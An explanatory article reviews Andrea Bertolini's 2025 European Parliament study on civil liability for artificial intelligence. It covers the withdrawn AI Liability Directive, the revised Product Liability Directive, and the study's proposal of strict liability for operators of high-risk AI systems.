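# Andrea Bertolini's 2025 European Parliament study on civil liability for artificial intelligence

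## What the study is and why Parliament asked for it

Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from a fine or a criminal penalty. In the European Union, most civil liability rules are national. They are hard to apply to AI systems because several companies and people usually influence what a system does, and a victim may struggle to show which of them was at fault. In July 2025, the European Parliament published Andrea Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study of who should pay in such cases. The study finds the EU's two main attempts to solve this problem inadequate and argues for one EU-wide rule covering high-risk AI systems, the class on which EU law already places the heaviest duties.

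Bertolini is an associate professor of private law at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, where he directs a research centre on the regulation of robotics and AI. Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs requested the study, and a policy department that does research for Parliament's committees commissioned it. Parliament's website dates the study to 24 July 2025. According to a disclaimer near the front, the opinions are the author's sole responsibility and may differ from Parliament's official position. The disclaimer is routine, but it matters here because Parliament was then split over the law that the study assesses.

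Bertolini had already written a study for the same committee in 2020, under almost the same title. According to its abstract (European Parliament, 2020), that study proposed that the party best able to control and manage a technology's risks should be strictly liable, as a single entry point for litigation. The 2025 study includes this earlier work in its history of the debate, so that history is partly an account of Bertolini's own side. It describes the work in the third person, as the advice of "the expert", with his name in a footnote.

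### Fault, strict liability and two kinds of EU law

Suppose a robot lawnmower strays through a hedge and wrecks a neighbour's greenhouse. Under fault-based liability, the neighbour has to prove damage, fault and causality, according to a briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023). Here, that means proving that the greenhouse is broken, that the owner breached a duty of care (say, by ignoring a warning that the boundary sensor had failed), and that the breach led to the damage. If the owner did everything a careful person would do, the neighbour bears the loss. Under strict liability, the neighbour has to prove only the damage and its cause, and the owner pays even if they were careful, subject to any narrow defences the law allows.

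Much of the dispute over AI liability concerns the other distinction, between EU regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly, in the same words, in every member state, while a directive sets a result that each state passes its own law to reach. The twenty-seven national versions can differ in wording, and courts can widen those differences through their rulings.

### From liability first to safety duties first

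According to Bertolini, EU policy on AI began with compensation for victims. In a February 2017 resolution on robotics, Parliament asked for strict or risk-based liability for whoever controls and benefits from a robot. It also asked for compulsory insurance to back that liability and a fund for victims who could find nobody liable. It left everything else, such as transparency or human oversight, to voluntary ethical codes.

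The European Commission, the EU's executive, followed a similar division of labour in 2018. It asked 52 experts to write ethical guidelines, which appeared in 2019 and bound nobody, and it appointed separate expert groups on liability. One of those liability groups reported in 2019 in favour of no-fault liability for operators, meaning those who control an AI system and benefit from it. In October 2020 Parliament went further and voted for a draft regulation with strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. (Bertolini's main text puts the vote in November; his own footnote gives the correct date, 20 October.)

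Bertolini describes a reversal in EU policy after December 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen's first Commission took office. Binding liability rules accompanied by voluntary principles gave way to binding safety duties, with liability put off. In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which sets duties that companies must meet before and while their AI systems are on the market. The Act turned many of the topics in the voluntary guidelines into binding law but contained no compensation rules. On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a revision of the Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for defective products, and a new AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims under national law easier to prove. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, but the AI Liability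 Directive stalled.

The second half of that story is solid, but the first half needs a qualification. Parliament cannot propose EU legislation in this field. It can only ask the Commission to do so, and its 2017 and 2020 texts were both such requests. Bertolini's comparative table lists no binding measures for the Commission's 2018 communication. Parliament and the experts wanted liability rules to come first, and the Commission kept the idea on its agenda, but it did not propose any liability bills until 17 months after it had proposed the AI Act.

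The study's list of key findings mistakenly credits the 2019 experts with proposing "electronic personhood" for AI, which would make a machine a legal person that could owe damages. The chapter itself correctly traces the idea to Parliament's 2017 resolution, and cites the experts' report as evidence that the policy debate had dismissed treating machines as subjects of the law. Bertolini thinks legal personhood for an AI system would be a technical device, like the personhood of a company, and that liability rules and insurance work better.

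### The dispute over withdrawal

The study appeared while the proposed AI Liability Directive was awaiting withdrawal. The *Commission work programme 2025* (2025), dated 11 February, listed it among 37 proposals that the European Commission intended to withdraw within six months. The Commission cited "No foreseeable agreement" and promised to assess whether to table another proposal or try another approach. According to *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025), Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič told reporters that the Commission might keep the proposal if Parliament and the Council committed to serious work on it in the coming year.

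"No foreseeable agreement" seems to have been accurate, at least about the governments. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that they were generally uninterested from the start, with diplomats expressing indifference. The proposal's supporters in Parliament blamed the withdrawal on industry pressure for simpler rules. Some observers suspected American pressure, since US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. The EU denied any US influence, according to Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*. *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an article by legal scholars on Verfassungsblog, says the American stance might have played a part, but notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

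Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the decision before the Legal Affairs Committee on 9 April. Kroet (2025), in *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*, reports two arguments. First, the directive would not have produced uniform rules because member states implement directives differently; Virkkunen said she therefore favoured more regulations. Second, the EU had passed a great deal of digital law and should fully implement the AI Act and simplify existing rules before proposing more. Bertolini's key findings combine the first argument with the reason given in the work programme, attributing to the Commission both a lack of consensus and a fear of fragmentation. The work programme mentions only the lack of agreement, and Virkkunen raised fragmentation two months later.

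Parliament's internal market committee, which had an advisory role, changed its position during the spring. On 18 February it voted to keep working on liability rules (Kroet, 2025, *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules*). On 20 May it adopted an opinion rejecting the directive, by 32 votes to 15 according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion*, the committee argued that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive made the proposal redundant, that the Commission had relied on hypothetical scenarios without market data, and that new rules might encourage predatory lawsuits.

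Bertolini reports the vote of 20 May correctly but cites the draft opinion for it. That draft came from Kosma Złotowski, the committee's rapporteur (the member who steers a text through), and Kroet dates it to January, before the Commission's announcement. The error matters little because the adopted text kept the draft's conclusion. The European Parliament's page tracking the file, *AI liability directive*, likewise says the May opinion found the directive premature and unnecessary, and adds that it called on the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejection.

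The Legal Affairs Committee led the work, and its rapporteur, the German conservative Axel Voss, wanted to continue. Voss had also steered Parliament's 2020 draft regulation. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" and warned, in remarks to Kroet, that 27 national legal systems would now govern AI liability and suffocate European start-ups. He planned a draft report for June 2025 and a plenary vote for February 2026. The study his committee requested came out less than three weeks before the Commission's six months ran out, and the formal withdrawal followed in October.

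### Why an EU rule at all

Before judging any particular law, Bertolini asks what would justify one. He rejects the usual argument, that AI falls into a legal gap and leaves victims with nothing, because the absence of a special rule doesn't show that victims lack protection. Every member state has general fault-based rules, which courts regularly stretch to cover new facts. In his example, if someone invented a time machine overnight and a user got hurt the next day, a judge could still decide the case without a statute on time travel.

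Bertolini argues that existing liability rules can apply to AI and still work badly. General rules are flexible, so nobody knows beforehand how a court will apply them to a new technology. Producers and users face a legal risk they cannot price, and insurers charge for it, which raises what customers pay. Courts then decide similar cases differently, especially across borders. In 2022 the Commission raised a related concern in its explanatory memorandum, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *AI Liability Directive* (2024). It cited a 2020 survey in which 43% of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as the most relevant external obstacle. Opponents of EU action often point to the existing law. Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of the internal market committee, said in the April hearing that product liability law and national tort law (the general law of compensation for harm)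 were enough.

Since gaps in existing law don't settle whether the EU should legislate, Bertolini bases the decision on fragmentation and efficiency. By fragmentation he means member states applying different liability rules to the same product or service. He expects this partly because national laws still differ on basic concepts such as fault and causation, despite decades of academic work to harmonise them. Directives don't remove these differences. German and French courts, for example, have applied the original Product Liability Directive of 1985 quite differently. States have also begun to legislate on their own. Germany passed a law in 2021 on cars that drive themselves under defined conditions. Italy had a broader AI bill, which its Senate approved in March 2025 and which was before the Chamber of Deputies when he wrote. Once such laws are in place, companies and courts organise themselves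 around them, which makes them hard or impossible to replace with a common rule. Liability rules also influence how firms design products, so he thinks divergent rules could eventually lead to different products in different countries.

These two examples are fairly weak evidence for Bertolini's prediction. The German law concerns compensation, since it amends the country's compulsory insurance statute and its road traffic act, but it covers one narrow technology. Bertolini describes the Italian bill as setting out governance principles and measures for managing AI's risks and opportunities, and he points to no compensation rule in it. The examples show that national parliaments are willing to legislate on AI, but not yet that two countries treat the same AI accident differently under new AI laws. His prediction has stronger support in the record of the 1985 directive, under which countries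 diverged despite sharing a common EU text.

Bertolini's other test is efficiency. He is explicit that regulation is not always better than none. A new EU rule has to improve on what exists by getting victims compensated, reducing litigation and turning an unknown legal risk into a cost that a firm can calculate, insure and pass on in its prices. A rule with unclear scope, or one that conflicts with national concepts of fault, could make matters worse.

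Bertolini also answers the charge that EU law over-regulates business. He argues that a company selling one product under many national liability regimes is already over-regulated, and that the lack of an EU rule is the cause. Nannini, in a paper on the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, agrees that dropping harmonised rules adds complexity, and says this affects start-ups more than large foreign firms with bigger legal departments. The Commission drew the opposite conclusion. Virkkunen presented the withdrawal as a way to cut bureaucracy, and *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (Lagodinsky, 2025) reports her argument that additional liability rules could stifle innovation and investment. Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Legal Affairs Committee, replied that scrapping the directive would bring about what the Commission wanted to avoid.

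Bertolini overreaches when he writes that "compliance with liability rules cannot, by definition, increase costs", because a firm pays only for damage it causes. He contrasts this with the AI Act, whose initial compliance cost he puts at 400,000 euros on average. He has a point for society as a whole, since the damage exists whoever pays for it. But a rule that lets more victims win shifts losses from victims to the firm. Although Bertolini would call that the purpose of the rule, a company deciding whether to launch a product in Europe would still count it as a cost.

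Virkkunen compared a new EU law with the digital law already in force, so any addition looked like a burden. Bertolini compares it with the national laws he expects member states to pass if the EU doesn't act, so his case weakens if they mostly leave AI liability alone. The two are closer on the form of the law than the dispute suggests. Both complain that directives produce uneven results, and that complaint doesn't apply to the regulation Bertolini would ideally like.

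## Why the study finds the two EU directives inadequate

Bertolini illustrates the gaps in EU law with two accidents. In one, diagnostic software misses a lesion on a patient's scan. In the other, a car's autonomous driving system malfunctions and the car hits a guard rail. The Commission designed the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Liability Directive to jointly cover cases like these.

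### What a victim must prove against a producer

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) is the final text of the European Union's revised product liability rules. Under Article 10, a claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Software now counts as a product. The directive covers only products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so there are no rulings under it yet, and the 1985 directive still governs older products.

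Under Article 7, a product is "defective" only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A computer that won't switch on isn't defective in this sense, because it hurts nobody. Bertolini treats the missed lesion in much the same way. In his view, the software performed badly, as a doctor reading the scan might, but it wasn't unsafe. If the MRI machine had short-circuited and injured the patient, the directive would apply. He accepts that a court could stretch "defect" to cover the missed lesion, but the patient's case would then depend on how one judge interprets the word.

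The 2024 text gives the patient a better argument than this suggests. Article 7 lists circumstances that courts must consider when deciding whether a product is defective. If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", as a smoke alarm's is, any failure to fulfil that purpose counts towards a finding of defect. A patient's lawyer could argue that cancer-detection software has the same purpose, since doctors look for lesions to treat them before they do harm. The producer would answer that the software only informs the doctor, and that the doctor prevents the harm. Bertolini leaves this provision out of his discussion of defect, and it makes his distinction between safety and performance less firm than he presents it.

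Even on a generous reading of Article 7, a single missed lesion doesn't show that the software fell below the expected level of safety, because all diagnostic software misses some lesions, as do all radiologists. The patient would need to know how often the software misses lesions of that kind and how often is too often. The producer probably has the miss rate, but the directive doesn't set an acceptable limit.

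Article 9 could help the patient get the producer's figure. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Bertolini objects that claimants need some evidence before they can get more, that arguments over what is proportionate will cause delay, and that a producer could overwhelm the claimant with documents. The directive partly addresses the last objection, because it lets courts require evidence in an easily understandable form, but the patient may still need to pay an expert to interpret it.

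Article 10 contains other rebuttable presumptions, which are facts the court takes as true unless the defendant disproves them. The court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. These presumptions help the car's owner more than the patient, whose missed lesion may not look like a malfunction. A car that steers itself into a barrier in good weather has obviously malfunctioned, provided the owner can show that the autonomous function was on.

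### The presumption for complex cases

Bertolini is most critical of Article 10(4), which covers cases that remain too hard to prove after disclosure. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that what they cannot prove is at least likely. None of the directive's articles defines "excessive difficulties" or "likely". Courts could therefore decide the same facts differently, and some could hold a producer liable on little more than proof that someone was hurt while using a complicated product.

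Bertolini writes that the generous reading could amount to absolute liability, which a defendant cannot escape. That's an overstatement, because Article 10(5) allows the defendant to rebut each of these presumptions and the defences in Article 11 remain available. In practice, the right to rebut may be of little use to the producer of an opaque system, who could find it as hard to disprove a defect as the patient finds it to prove one. His complaint about unpredictability doesn't depend on liability being absolute. If a patient can show a 60% chance that the software was defective, one court might call that "likely" and another might not, and an insurer has to price the policy without knowing which court will hear the claim.

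A producer can also avoid liability after the claimant has proved a defect. Under the development-risk defence in Article 11, the producer must prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The maker of the diagnostic software might argue, for example, that no available test could have exposed its blind spot for a rare tumour. Bertolini says that this defence brings fault back into a supposedly strict rule, since it excuses a producer who could not have done better. The 2024 wording also refers to knowledge during the period when the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which includes the ability to supply updates. A company that still updates its software may therefore have difficulty relying on the state of knowledge at launch.

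### The owner who cannot claim for the car

Article 6 of the directive excludes damage to the defective product itself. In the guard-rail case, if nobody is hurt, the car is likely to be the largest loss, and its owner cannot claim compensation for it from the manufacturer under the directive. Bertolini concludes that the owner wouldn't bother to sue. He cites a 2016 ruling by Italy's Court of Cassation on a camper van that caught fire. The van had cost more than 70,000 euros, but the court would consider compensation only for the belongings inside it.

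Article 6 also rules out the argument that the driving software was the defective product and the car was separate property that it damaged, at least when the carmaker installed the software or agreed to its installation. The wording seems to leave room for a claim over software that the owner added without the carmaker's involvement. The guard rail's owner is probably worse off, because only natural persons can claim for their own losses under the directive, and a road authority isn't one.

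The exclusion matters less if the crash injures someone, because the directive covers personal injury. The directive also leaves contract claims and national tort law untouched, so the car's owner may have a remedy under one of those, depending on the country.

### What the record of the 1985 directive shows

Bertolini expects victims to make little use of the revised directive because they made little use of the old one. He cites a 2018 evaluation for the Commission, in which the consultancy Ernst & Young and two partners found 798 court cases across 25 member states over about 16 years. Claimants won at most 60% of the cases decided under the old directive, and 20% of judgments on defective products rested on other law, such as contract or general tort law.

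The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018), which draws on the same research, treats the number 798 much more cautiously. The researchers used national databases that often didn't list every case, and their French figures left out first-instance decisions. The Commission assumed that the total was an underestimate. It also reported that parties settled 46% of claims by direct negotiation and resolved 32% in court, with most of the rest going to mediation, arbitration or similar procedures. These percentages can't be used to work out the true number of claims, because many settlements were confidential and the data were incomplete.

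The low number of judgments could therefore have two explanations. Bertolini attributes it to litigation so costly and uncertain that victims gave up or used other laws. The European Commission suggested that producers might "fear" the directive and settle before trial. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many injured people never made a claim and how much those who settled received.

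The success rate is also hard to interpret. Bertolini counts it against the directive, although claimants won most of the cases that reached judgment (476 of 798). If the parties tended to settle the clear cases, the ones that reached court would be unusually difficult, and the win rate would be a poor measure of how victims fared overall.

The 20% figure is better evidence of poor harmonisation than of poor compensation, since a victim who wins under contract law still receives compensation. It's also hard to reconcile with the European Commission's summary, based on 14 states, in which contract law accounts for 68% of the legislation claimants invoked and general tort law for 21%. The figures are consistent only if the Commission's breakdown covers just the claims that relied on other law.

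According to the European Commission, 53% of rejected claims failed because the claimant couldn't prove the defect or its link to the damage, while only 4% failed because of the development-risk defence. These figures support Bertolini's emphasis on the burden of proof, but they suggest that the defence has mattered less in court than in theory. The Commission noted that the defence may come up more often once more claimants get past the burden of proof, which the new presumptions should help them do.

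None of this evidence concerns AI. The nearest case was a Bulgarian claim for about 800 euros over information lost from an external hard disk. The claim failed, partly because the claimant couldn't prove the information had ever been on the disk.

The old figures also reflect the 1985 directive's 500-euro threshold for property damage, which the new directive dropped. The European Commission reported that in four out of five cases people didn't claim because their damage fell below it. Bertolini lists the threshold among the old directive's failings, then writes that its limits on compensable damage "remain essentially unchanged" in the new one. He is wrong about the threshold, which no longer appears in Article 6, and the new directive also covers the loss of private data. He is right that it still excludes damage to the product itself.

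Bertolini isn't alone in his pessimism. Advocate Magazine's *Products liability in the European Union* (2025), by a UK-based author, says that strict liability under the 1985 directive "has rarely worked" and calls the new regime "fool's gold".

### Wagner's case for the revised directive

Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, takes almost the opposite view, and Bertolini cites him as the alternative. In *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024), Wagner calls the reform a "complete overhaul" built on coherent principles, the most basic being that whoever has control should be liable. As cars become self-driving, the driver becomes a passenger and the manufacturer decides how the car behaves, so the manufacturer should bear the cost of accidents. He therefore thinks the Commission was right to update the product rules instead of writing a new law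 aimed at users, and he saw no urgent case for the AI Liability Directive.

Wagner and Bertolini reach different verdicts but agree on several points. Like Bertolini, Wagner thinks the 1985 rule was never purely strict, because the definition of defect contained much of the analysis courts use to judge negligence. He also criticises the exclusion of commercial property and accepts that national law will have to fill the remaining gaps. They differ mainly on the purpose of product liability. Wagner wants it to make manufacturers weigh the full cost of accidents when they design a product, and a test of defect suits that purpose. Bertolini doubts that liability has much effect on design and cares mostly about compensating victims at low cost, so he sees the same test as an expensive obstacle.

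Wagner's principle is most convincing for a fully self-driving car. In Bertolini's examples, a human still has some control, because the driver can switch the system off and the doctor may also read the scan. Assigning liability by control doesn't identify one responsible party in those cases, and the victim may still have to find out who was in control at the crucial moment.

### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

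The Commission's 2022 proposal was meant to cover what the product rules left out. In passages that Bertolini quotes, the Commission argued that the complexity and opacity of AI could make it too difficult or expensive for victims to prove a claim. Like Bertolini, it also worried that courts would adapt existing rules unpredictably. The proposal applied to any type of damage and any type of victim, within the limits of national law. In principle, this filled the gaps in both examples, since the patient wouldn't have needed to describe a missed lesion as a lack of safety and the owner could have claimed for the car.

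The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive left national fault-based rules in place and added help with evidence. Article 3 allowed a court to order the provider or deployer of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. (Under the AI Act, a provider develops a system and markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses it under its own authority.) The claimant first had to show that the claim was plausible and make every proportionate attempt to get the evidence from the defendant. If the defendant defied the order, the court would presume a breach of the duty of care that the evidence was supposed to prove. Bertolini finds it arbitrary that the court would not also presume causation, which can be just as hard to prove.

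Article 4 dealt with causation by dividing it into two links:

$$\text{fault} \rightarrow \text{AI output} \rightarrow \text{damage}$$

The court would presume the link from fault to output if three conditions held:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3.
- It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one.
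- The claimant had proved that the output, or the failure to produce one, caused the damage.

For high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted as fault. For instance, a provider was at fault if it used poor training data or failed to achieve adequate accuracy, and a deployer was at fault if it ignored the instructions or failed to monitor the system.

Suppose the developer of the diagnostic software trained it on unsuitable scans. The patient would have to prove this, or have the court presume it after the developer refused to disclose its records. They would then have to show that the bad data had probably contributed to the missed lesion. If they did, the court would presume that it had, unless the developer proved otherwise. This presumption would help the patient by sparing them from explaining how the model works internally, but they would still need medical evidence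 that the missed lesion made them worse off, for example because earlier treatment would have worked.

### Where the presumption meets shared control

In Bertolini's variant of the guard-rail crash, a car with an optional autonomous function leaves the road on a bend and hits a parked vehicle. A component might have failed, or the driver might have switched the system off or ignored a warning to take over. To use the presumption, the victim has to prove that the AI system's output caused the damage. If the "AI system" means the whole car, this is trivial, because the car plainly hit the other vehicle. The result would be close to strict liability for any accident while someone is using the technology. If a court instead wants to know whether the software or the driver steered the car off the road, the victim has to reconstruct most of the accident before the presumption helps.

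Bertolini calls this circular, since victims would need to establish causation to get help with causation. The objection is strong when human and machine actions are hard to separate, but it doesn't cover every case. A driving log might show whether the human or the software was steering, even if nobody can explain why the software steered badly. Article 3 offered a way to get that log if the system was high-risk. The victim could then use the presumption to connect the bad steering to the developer's breach.

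The presumption would also not have covered some ordinary kinds of fault. As Bertolini reads the proposal, a driver who broke a general traffic rule while using the system would not have breached an AI-specific duty, so the victim would have had to rely on national law alone. The presumption would have applied to private users only if they had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had failed to set its operating conditions when they were required and able to do so.

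### The conflict with national ideas of fault

Bertolini's other example concerns doctors in private practice who use AI for diagnosis. Under the tort law he describes, a court asks whether the relevant knowledge or standard of care existed, and then whether this particular doctor could reasonably have been expected to meet it in the circumstances. The proposal used a more objective idea of fault, which he traces to German law, in which breaking a rule of conduct is enough. For a doctor deploying a high-risk system, fault would depend largely on whether they had followed the instructions, used suitable input data and monitored the system.

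Bertolini foresees two possible bad outcomes. Courts might hardly ever apply the directive, on the grounds that a doctor's judgement always contributes to the harm and the AI's operation alone never causes it. Or they might apply it every time a doctor uses AI, and so judge that doctor by a different standard from a colleague who reads the same scan without it.

The Commission answered that, apart from the presumptions, the directive would not affect national rules on how to determine fault. On that view, a patient could use a breach of the AI Act to help establish causation, while the national court judged malpractice as before. Bertolini finds this implausible because the presumption only works once the court has accepted the directive's own version of fault. His objection is reasonable for countries that judge fault by the individual's circumstances, but less so for those that already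 treat the breach of a conduct rule as fault. It also shows a difficulty with any light-touch measure of this kind. To avoid the long and mostly unsuccessful effort to harmonise European private law, the Commission had to attach its presumptions to concepts that vary between countries.

Bertolini predicted that claimants would mostly ignore the AI Liability Directive and use more favourable national rules, as some had under the 1985 directive. The Commission withdrew the proposal, so no court will test this prediction. The withdrawal also makes his objections to the product rules more important, because those rules now have to cover far more of the harm AI causes than the Commission planned when it proposed the two directives together. He says his objections would matter much less if the rules were only a fallback for the occasional faulty product.

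## The strict liability rule the study proposes

Bertolini proposes that whoever professionally runs a high-risk AI system should pay for the harm it causes, even if they were careful and the system had no defect. His model is the draft regulation that Parliament adopted in October 2020. Under that draft, the "operator" of a high-risk system was strictly liable and had to buy insurance. Operators of all other AI systems were presumed to be at fault unless they could show, for instance, that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed its updates. Bertolini keeps the strict rule for high-risk systems, drops the presumed-fault rule for other systems and changes who has to pay.

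### Which systems the rule covers

Ideally, Bertolini would define classes of AI applications by their technology and use, and write a liability rule for each class that needs one, instead of a single rule for all AI. The term "AI" covers industrial robots, trading algorithms and, in his example, a smart toothbrush. Medical malpractice and road accidents already have separate liability rules because lawmakers wanted to give doctors and drivers different incentives, and he sees no reason to merge them when AI is involved. The main drawback of separate rules is the time and cost of passing so many laws.

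Bertolini's 2020 study took this approach, with case studies on industrial robots, automated driving, medical robots and diagnostic tools, and drones. It already proposed strict liability for a single party but called distinctions based on anticipated risk "insufficient and unnecessary", because nobody had the data to calculate how severe and frequent the harm would be.

The 2025 proposal covers only AI systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. Bertolini is still not convinced that this class measures risk well. He says it reflects policy choices, and that lawmakers set no criteria for comparing the dangers of the systems in it. He accepts it because the EU has built the AI Act around it, and a liability law with different boundaries would be hard to coordinate with the Act.

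This is a sensible compromise, but it produces some arbitrary results. Bertolini describes two industrial robots that use AI to avoid obstacles in similar settings. EU law requires outside certification for only one of them, and that requirement helps determine which systems are high-risk. Someone hit by the robot that needs certification might therefore get compensation without proving fault or a defect, while someone hit by the other robot would have to prove one of the two.

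It may also be unclear whether a system is high-risk. Article 6 of the AI Act requires several judgements, and a provider can document its own view that a system in a listed field isn't high-risk. No official procedure settles the matter. Under the proposed rule, a lot of money could depend on the classification, so defendants would have reason to contest it, and courts in two countries could disagree about the same product. Bertolini recommends a mechanism to certify the classification in advance, but he doesn't design one. Without such a mechanism, parties could in many cases end up arguing about whether a system was high-risk instead of whether it was defective.

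Victims of other AI systems would have to rely on national law and the revised Product Liability Directive. Bertolini fears that a separate EU regime for "all other AI" would have no clear lower limit and would gradually replace most national tort law as AI spread. He would rather leave out some applications that deserve a rule, and notes that the EU can revise the high-risk list. Still, someone harmed by a general-purpose chatbot's advice about their medicines would probably be worse off than under the 2020 draft, which would have presumed the operator's fault.

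### Why one party should pay first

The 2020 draft allowed one system to have several operators. A "frontend" operator controlled its use, while a "backend" operator supplied data and continuing technical support. They were jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from any liable operator, who could then recover a share from the others. Bertolini argues that this protection fails when nobody knows what caused the accident.

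In Bertolini's example, a man who has lost both arms wears a bionic prosthesis that uses AI to interpret signals from his nerves. He drives an adapted car off the road and dies. He may have steered badly, or the prosthesis may have misread a signal. The maintenance company may have done poor work, or he may have missed a maintenance appointment. Some of these causes could have combined, while others rule each other out.

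Bertolini contrasts this with a textbook case in which two hunters fire at the same moment and one bullet kills a third hunter. Both did the same dangerous thing, so a court can reasonably hold both liable even if it can't tell whose bullet it was. The prosthesis case is more like finding a dead hunter and not knowing whether the cause was a gunshot, a wolf or a falling branch. Joint and several liability would help the family only against parties who are liable to begin with, and because the main difficulty is working out who those parties are, the family would have to sue everyone to be safe.

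This criticism assumes that the 2020 draft made each operator liable only for the risk it controlled. The draft's Article 4, which Bertolini wants the new rule to mirror, is broader and makes the operator liable for any harm caused by an activity, device or process "driven by that AI-system". Under that wording, the family could recover from the maintenance company, if it counted as an operator, without showing that the maintenance was bad. Bertolini considers this reading and rejects it, partly because every operator would then buy insurance against every accident. Duplicate insurance would be wasteful, but operators could limit it by agreeing in their contracts which of them buys it.

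Bertolini himself proposes that each system have one operator, the last party to come into contact with the victim while controlling the system to provide a product or service. The victim then knows whom to sue, and the companies can dispute responsibility among themselves later.

Even with a single defendant, the family in the prosthesis case would still have to show that the prosthesis, rather than the man's steering, caused the crash, because the rule covers harm that the AI system causes. Bertolini writes that his approach would "radically avoid any need for complex causal assessments". That would be true only if the operator paid for every accident that happened while the system was in use, and he criticises the AI Liability Directive because one reading of it came close to that result.

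### How two liable parties fit with a single operator

In the abstract, Bertolini calls for a regime built around a "single responsible operator". In the chapter itself, he says it would be preferable to use the AI Act's terms and make both the provider and the deployer strictly liable, each for its own activity. He thinks each accident would still have one defendant, because simple facts would show whether the victim was dealing with the provider or the deployer. For example, a patient deals with the clinic, which is the deployer of the diagnostic software. The buyer of a self-driving car deals with the company that markets it, which is the provider. The buyer isn't a deployer, because the AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

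The test fits bystanders less naturally, since a pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi wasn't dealing with anyone. Bertolini would presumably hold the taxi firm liable, because it was using the system professionally at the time. That seems workable, even if the carmaker controls the software and the taxi firm only sends out the cars. He adds that joint and several liability "could also be considered" as further protection for victims. This is surprising after his long argument against it, and it would bring back the duplicate insurance he wants to avoid.

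Making the provider liable also changes the proposal more than Bertolini acknowledges. He praises the 2020 draft for making someone other than the producer liable, but a provider is often the producer. For privately owned cars, his preferred version would make the manufacturer liable, as Wagner also wants, but the victim wouldn't have to prove a defect.

### What the victim proves and recovers

The victim would have to prove the damage and show that a high-risk AI system caused it. The operator couldn't avoid liability by showing that it had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The only definite defence would be force majeure, meaning an extraordinary event outside the operator's control, such as an earthquake. Bertolini would also consider an exemption where the victim's "totally reckless" behaviour was the main cause.

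The 2020 draft capped compensation at two million euros for death or injury and one million for property damage or significant immaterial harm that led to economic loss. Several people hurt in one incident had to share the capped amount. Bertolini wants no EU limits on the amount of compensation or the type of damage covered, partly because two million euros would be far too little for a driverless-car crash with several victims. He would also let victims claim for damage to the AI system itself.

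The rule would clearly improve on the revised Product Liability Directive in the guard-rail crash. If the autonomous function caused the crash, the owner could recover the car's value, without proving a defect, from the company that marketed it. The road authority could probably claim for the rail too, since the proposal doesn't restrict claims to natural persons.

The missed lesion is a harder case. The patient would sue the clinic and wouldn't have to argue that poor performance is a lack of safety. They would still need medical evidence that the delay made them worse off, and proof that the software caused the delay. Unlike the AI Liability Directive, the 2020 wording that Bertolini wants to reuse doesn't expressly mention a failure to produce an output. If a court decided that such a failure counts, it would need something to compare the software with. A doctor working alone might have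 missed the same lesion, and then the software arguably made no difference.

If the court instead compared the software with a perfect reading, the clinic would have to pay for every harmful miss, even if the software missed fewer lesions than radiologists do. A clinic without the software would generally pay only for negligence. Bertolini objected to the AI Liability Directive because it could lead courts to judge doctors differently depending on whether they used AI, but his own rule would widen that difference. Some clinics might avoid software that finds more cancers, depending largely on how much the extra liability cost them.

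### How a loss becomes a price

Bertolini expects businesses to insure against this liability and pass the cost on to customers. The following figures are invented. Suppose that clinics use a diagnostic program on a million scans a year, and that it causes 50 misses for which they must pay an average of 80,000 euros. The expected cost per scan is:

$$\frac{50}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 80{,}000 \text{ euros} = 4 \text{ euros}$$

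A clinic that reads 5,000 scans a year would face one such claim every four years on average. It can't easily plan for an 80,000-euro bill at an unknown date. An insurer that covers all the clinics could charge 5 euros per scan, with 4 euros going to claims and 1 euro to its own costs and profit. The clinic would then pay a predictable 25,000 euros a year and could raise its price by up to 5 euros per scan. Bertolini notes that how much of the cost it passes on depends on how sensitive its customers are to price.

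A strict rule makes this calculation easier because the insurer doesn't have to guess whether a court will find the clinic careless. But the insurer also needs to know how often the software misses lesions, and new software has little or no claims history. If the plausible number of payable misses ranged from 25 to 100, the expected cost would be 2 to 8 euros per scan, and a cautious insurer would base its price on the upper figure.

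The same figures show that a liability rule can raise a firm's costs, although Bertolini claims it cannot. If only 10 of the 50 patients could win under today's rules, the clinics would pay 80 cents per scan now, and the strict rule would raise that to 4 euros.

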